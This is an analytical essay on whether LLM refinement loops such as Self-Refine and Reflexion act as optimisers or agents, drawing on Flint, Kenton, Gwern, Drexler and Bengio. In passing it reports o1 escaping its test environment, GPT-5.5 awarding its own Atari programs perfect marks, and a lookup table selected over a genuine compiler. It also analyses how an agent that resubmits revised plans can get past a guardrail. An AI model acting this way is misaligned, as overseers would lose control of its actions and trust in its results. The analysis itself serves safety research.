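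$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calculates that reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation. A loop that returns the highest-scoring of 32 drafts lands in about the top 1/32 of the model's own drafts by the judge's ranking, which counts as about 5 bits. If the drafts are equally good, the loop adds nothing when they are ranked by actual quality. A fair measure of what the loop adds starts from the model's own first drafts, because even a first draft would be extremely improbable among random strings of letters.

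Yudkowsky adds that describing something as an optimiser is useful only if no simpler description predicts its behaviour equally well. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without saying it wants to. The description becomes useful when we can predict the outcome but not the detailed steps.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks instead at how a system responds to disturbance. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x:

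$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and it still settles at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. Flint allows any number as the first guess, but not all of them lead to 1.414. From −1 this program settles at −1.414, and from 0 it stops at once.

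A growing tree is an optimising system because it recovers from losing a branch, whereas bouncing billiard balls are not, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest. No separate part of the tree does the optimising, so Flint treats agents as a subset of optimising systems. A system may be closer to being an agent if it is retargetable, which means that a tiny change, such as altering a few values in a robot's memory, gives it a different target.

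Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process tries candidates, gets feedback on each and returns one, so a bad candidate only wastes time. Simulated annealing works this way. In control, a system takes a single path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next, as with a heat-seeking missile. A chess program does both, searching through possible moves to choose real ones it can't take back. Demski considers a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like, but thinks systems become agent-like at some point before that.

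*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. An agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right and ends up where it intended 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had learned this would switch. A rock may block a pipe well, but it fails the test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

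A thermostat fails the test because it would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the process of training a system by reinforcement learning is an agent by this definition, but that the system generally isn't one once training ends and its behaviour is frozen.

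### Three loops compared

The table applies these accounts to a model that revises an abstract until the text stops changing, Self-Refine with a judge that scores each draft, and Reflexion in a household game.

| | Polishing an abstract | Self-Refine with a judge | Reflexion in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A text the model leaves alone | A high score | The game's signal that the task is complete |
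| Who set it | The user's instruction and the model's training | Whoever wrote the scoring prompt, as the judge interprets it | The game's designers |
| Recovers from | Clumsy wording | Faults that the judge notices | Many failed attempts |
| Doesn't recover from | A lost fact | A faulty judge | Misleading notes, until newer ones replace them |
| Acts beyond its own text | No | No | Yes, in a simulated house that resets |

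The loop is an optimising system for style but not for content. The model will probably smooth out a clumsy phrase that someone adds to a settled abstract, but the loop can't restore a deleted main result, because the information is no longer in the text.

A refinement loop can reach a predictable end that nobody chose. Llama3-8B, for example, reached the same accuracy ceiling from every starting point, which looks like optimisation by Flint's definition. A loop that polishes an abstract fails the test from *Discovering Agents*. If readers began to prefer longer abstracts, the loop would produce the same text as before, because it gets no information about readers.

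Adding a judge makes the loop much easier to retarget, because a new line in the scoring prompt is enough to send the drafts in another direction. There is also a fairly clear separation between the judge and author, which do the revising, and the draft they revise. The loop can recover from damage to the draft, but not from faults in the judge or author, such as a blind spot in the judge.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar pair from reinforcement learning, called an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. Training makes the critic's predictions match the real reward, so the critic responds directly to changes in the world, while the actor responds only through the critic. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Self-Refine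 has the same two roles, but nothing trains its judge to match what readers think, so the author adapts only to the judge's score. If a builder replaces that score with clicks from real readers, the same author begins adapting to people.

The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a system's real goal, the method can label the step just before it as the goal. Researchers who include only drafts and scores will therefore conclude that Self-Refine pursues the score, even if the score is only a step toward its real goal.

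Reflexion comes closest to being an agent. Suppose the game moved the lamp from desk 1 to desk 2 for all later attempts. The next attempt might fail because of the old note, but the model could then write a new one and go to desk 2. Because the notes can change even though the weights are frozen, the model and its memory together can pass a test that a frozen system fails. This ability varies by task, and Reflexion's notes did not help it in the online shop.

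The test is harder to apply to a language model, because the model may answer differently without any loop if someone describes the change in the prompt. In Reflexion, by contrast, the system learns about the change from the consequences of its own actions.

Within one attempt, Reflexion is a controller, since walking to the wrong desk uses up a move. Across attempts it is closer to selection, because the game resets the house and a failure wastes only time. An agent that sends emails or deletes files gets no such reset, so the same loop would be a controller throughout, and the failures it learns from would have real effects.

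### What keeps a loop going

Unaided loops tend to settle quickly, as GPT-5.5's did on the abstracts. This suggests that the loop had no further target, but it doesn't show that the loop wasn't optimising, since an optimising process also stops when it reaches an optimum.

Loops with an outside score can continue for much longer. When agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips, they always had a better score to aim for, and the gap between visible and real improvement grew over 100 steps. A score stops keeping the loop going if the loop can easily max it out, as happened when GPT-5.5 gave its own Atari programs perfect marks.

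These experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't isolate the effect of the score. Claude also kept adding to its scientific ideas without a score, because the instruction to be more novel has no natural end, but the additions made the ideas less useful. An open-ended instruction can therefore keep a loop going, but the loop needs a reliable score to make useful revisions.

### Why builders might prefer agents

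Holden Karnofsky, quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, distinguishes tools from agents by what they do with the result of a calculation. A tool such as Google Maps displays the route that scores best, while an agent carries out the action it has calculated to be best. By this standard, the first two loops in the table are tools, and Reflexion is an agent inside its game.

Gwern argues that competition will push builders from tools to agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes up half the time in each round, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed, so builders gain more from removing the person as the AI gets faster. Users also tend to want results rather than advice, as when they look up directions in order to get somewhere.

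The other part is that agents will be better even at answering questions, because they can decide which data to examine, when to consult outside sources and how long to keep working. A loop that decides whether to revise again is choosing how long to keep working. In Zhang's tests, a learned rule for when to revise helped one of the models.

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, and sometimes more, because it can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the system has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. If that held for a refinement loop, the loop should never do worse than a single answer, because it could return the first draft unchanged. But a prompt to review an answer doesn't provide that data, and GPT-4 lost accuracy on school mathematics when it reviewed its own answers.

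Gwern's idea of agency is also broad enough to include a network that chooses which part of an image to examine, so a refinement loop can be agentic in this sense without affecting anything outside the computer.

But the evidence on outside feedback does support the claim about builders. Loops usually improve more with feedback from tests, search engines and environments than with their own critiques, so builders have good reason to connect them to these sources. Those connections also let the system respond to the effects of its actions.

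*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If the argument is right, the model already has some agency before anyone builds a loop around it. Neither a few striking cases nor experiments that add a loop to a fixed model can establish how common this is.

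### Loops as bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and the development of new services. In this picture, agents are one class of service, and progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler argues that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that strong optimisation can constrain a system by focusing it on that task.

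Many refinement loops fit this description, since they return a text and stop. A loop can be both a service and an optimising system, because Flint treats optimising systems as a narrower category than AI services and a wider one than agents. A loop that counts as a service may therefore still optimise strongly for its target.

The results on reward hacking show a weakness in relying on a bounded task. When the task was to write a C compiler, one search still selected a lookup table over a genuine compiler. The task limited what the system was asked to produce, but not how it could raise the score. The only damage was a useless compiler, whereas an agent that removes a safeguard to finish its task does damage outside that task. What such a loop can affect depends on its permissions as well as its instructions.

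Drexler recognises a related danger in AI systems that give advice. Optimising for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, but a system can instead optimise the results that would follow if the client took the advice. Suppose two loops write investment plans. One scores each plan on its expected return if the client follows it, and the other on whether the client follows it. The second loop rewards more persuasive plans, even if they are no better. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour appealing but harmful messages, and that avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour needs more study.

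Drexler and Gwern clearly differ on incentives. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, report that the leading companies are increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. That favours Gwern's prediction about what companies would build, but companies can sell agents without letting them set strategy.

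### Predicting instead of acting

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could use these probabilities to design experiments, so research wouldn't require an agent. The paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether such a system would perform as well as agents. Gwern would doubt that it could.

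They also list ways to reduce the risk from agents, such as narrowing their knowledge, limiting their actions and shortening the period over which they can plan. Refinement loops often weaken the last two limits, since more rounds give a system longer to pursue a plan and tools give it more ways to act. The plan for Scientist AI rules out persistent recurrence, internal or external, to keep agency from emerging. Reflexion's memory is a simple form of external recurrence, because the model's notes become input to later attempts.

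Even a system that only predicts can influence events, because people act on its predictions. An election forecast, for example, might change the result. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a simulated world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect, which removes any benefit from making a forecast come true.

A separate problem arises when another system optimises against the predictions. In one proposed use, Scientist AI acts as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from an agent's suggested action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If the agent can revise a blocked plan and submit it again, the two form a refinement loop with the guardrail as the acceptance test. If the guardrail wrongly passes 1% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous versions passes is 63%.

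Bengio and colleagues warn that a planner with enough computing power can amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions. Their main protection is to train the system to estimate how reliable its own outputs are. They also choose a training objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power should bring the system's estimates closer to the correct probabilities. They plan further defences against attacks and unfamiliar situations while the system is running.

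Honest uncertainty would help if the guardrail reported low confidence on the plans it misjudges. But if it reports high confidence in a wrong judgment, an agent that finds the error can exploit it every time. The experiments with hidden Atari games also suggest telling the agent only whether it passed. Limiting resubmissions would help too. In the example, allowing three attempts instead of 100 lowers the chance that a dangerous plan gets through to about 3%.
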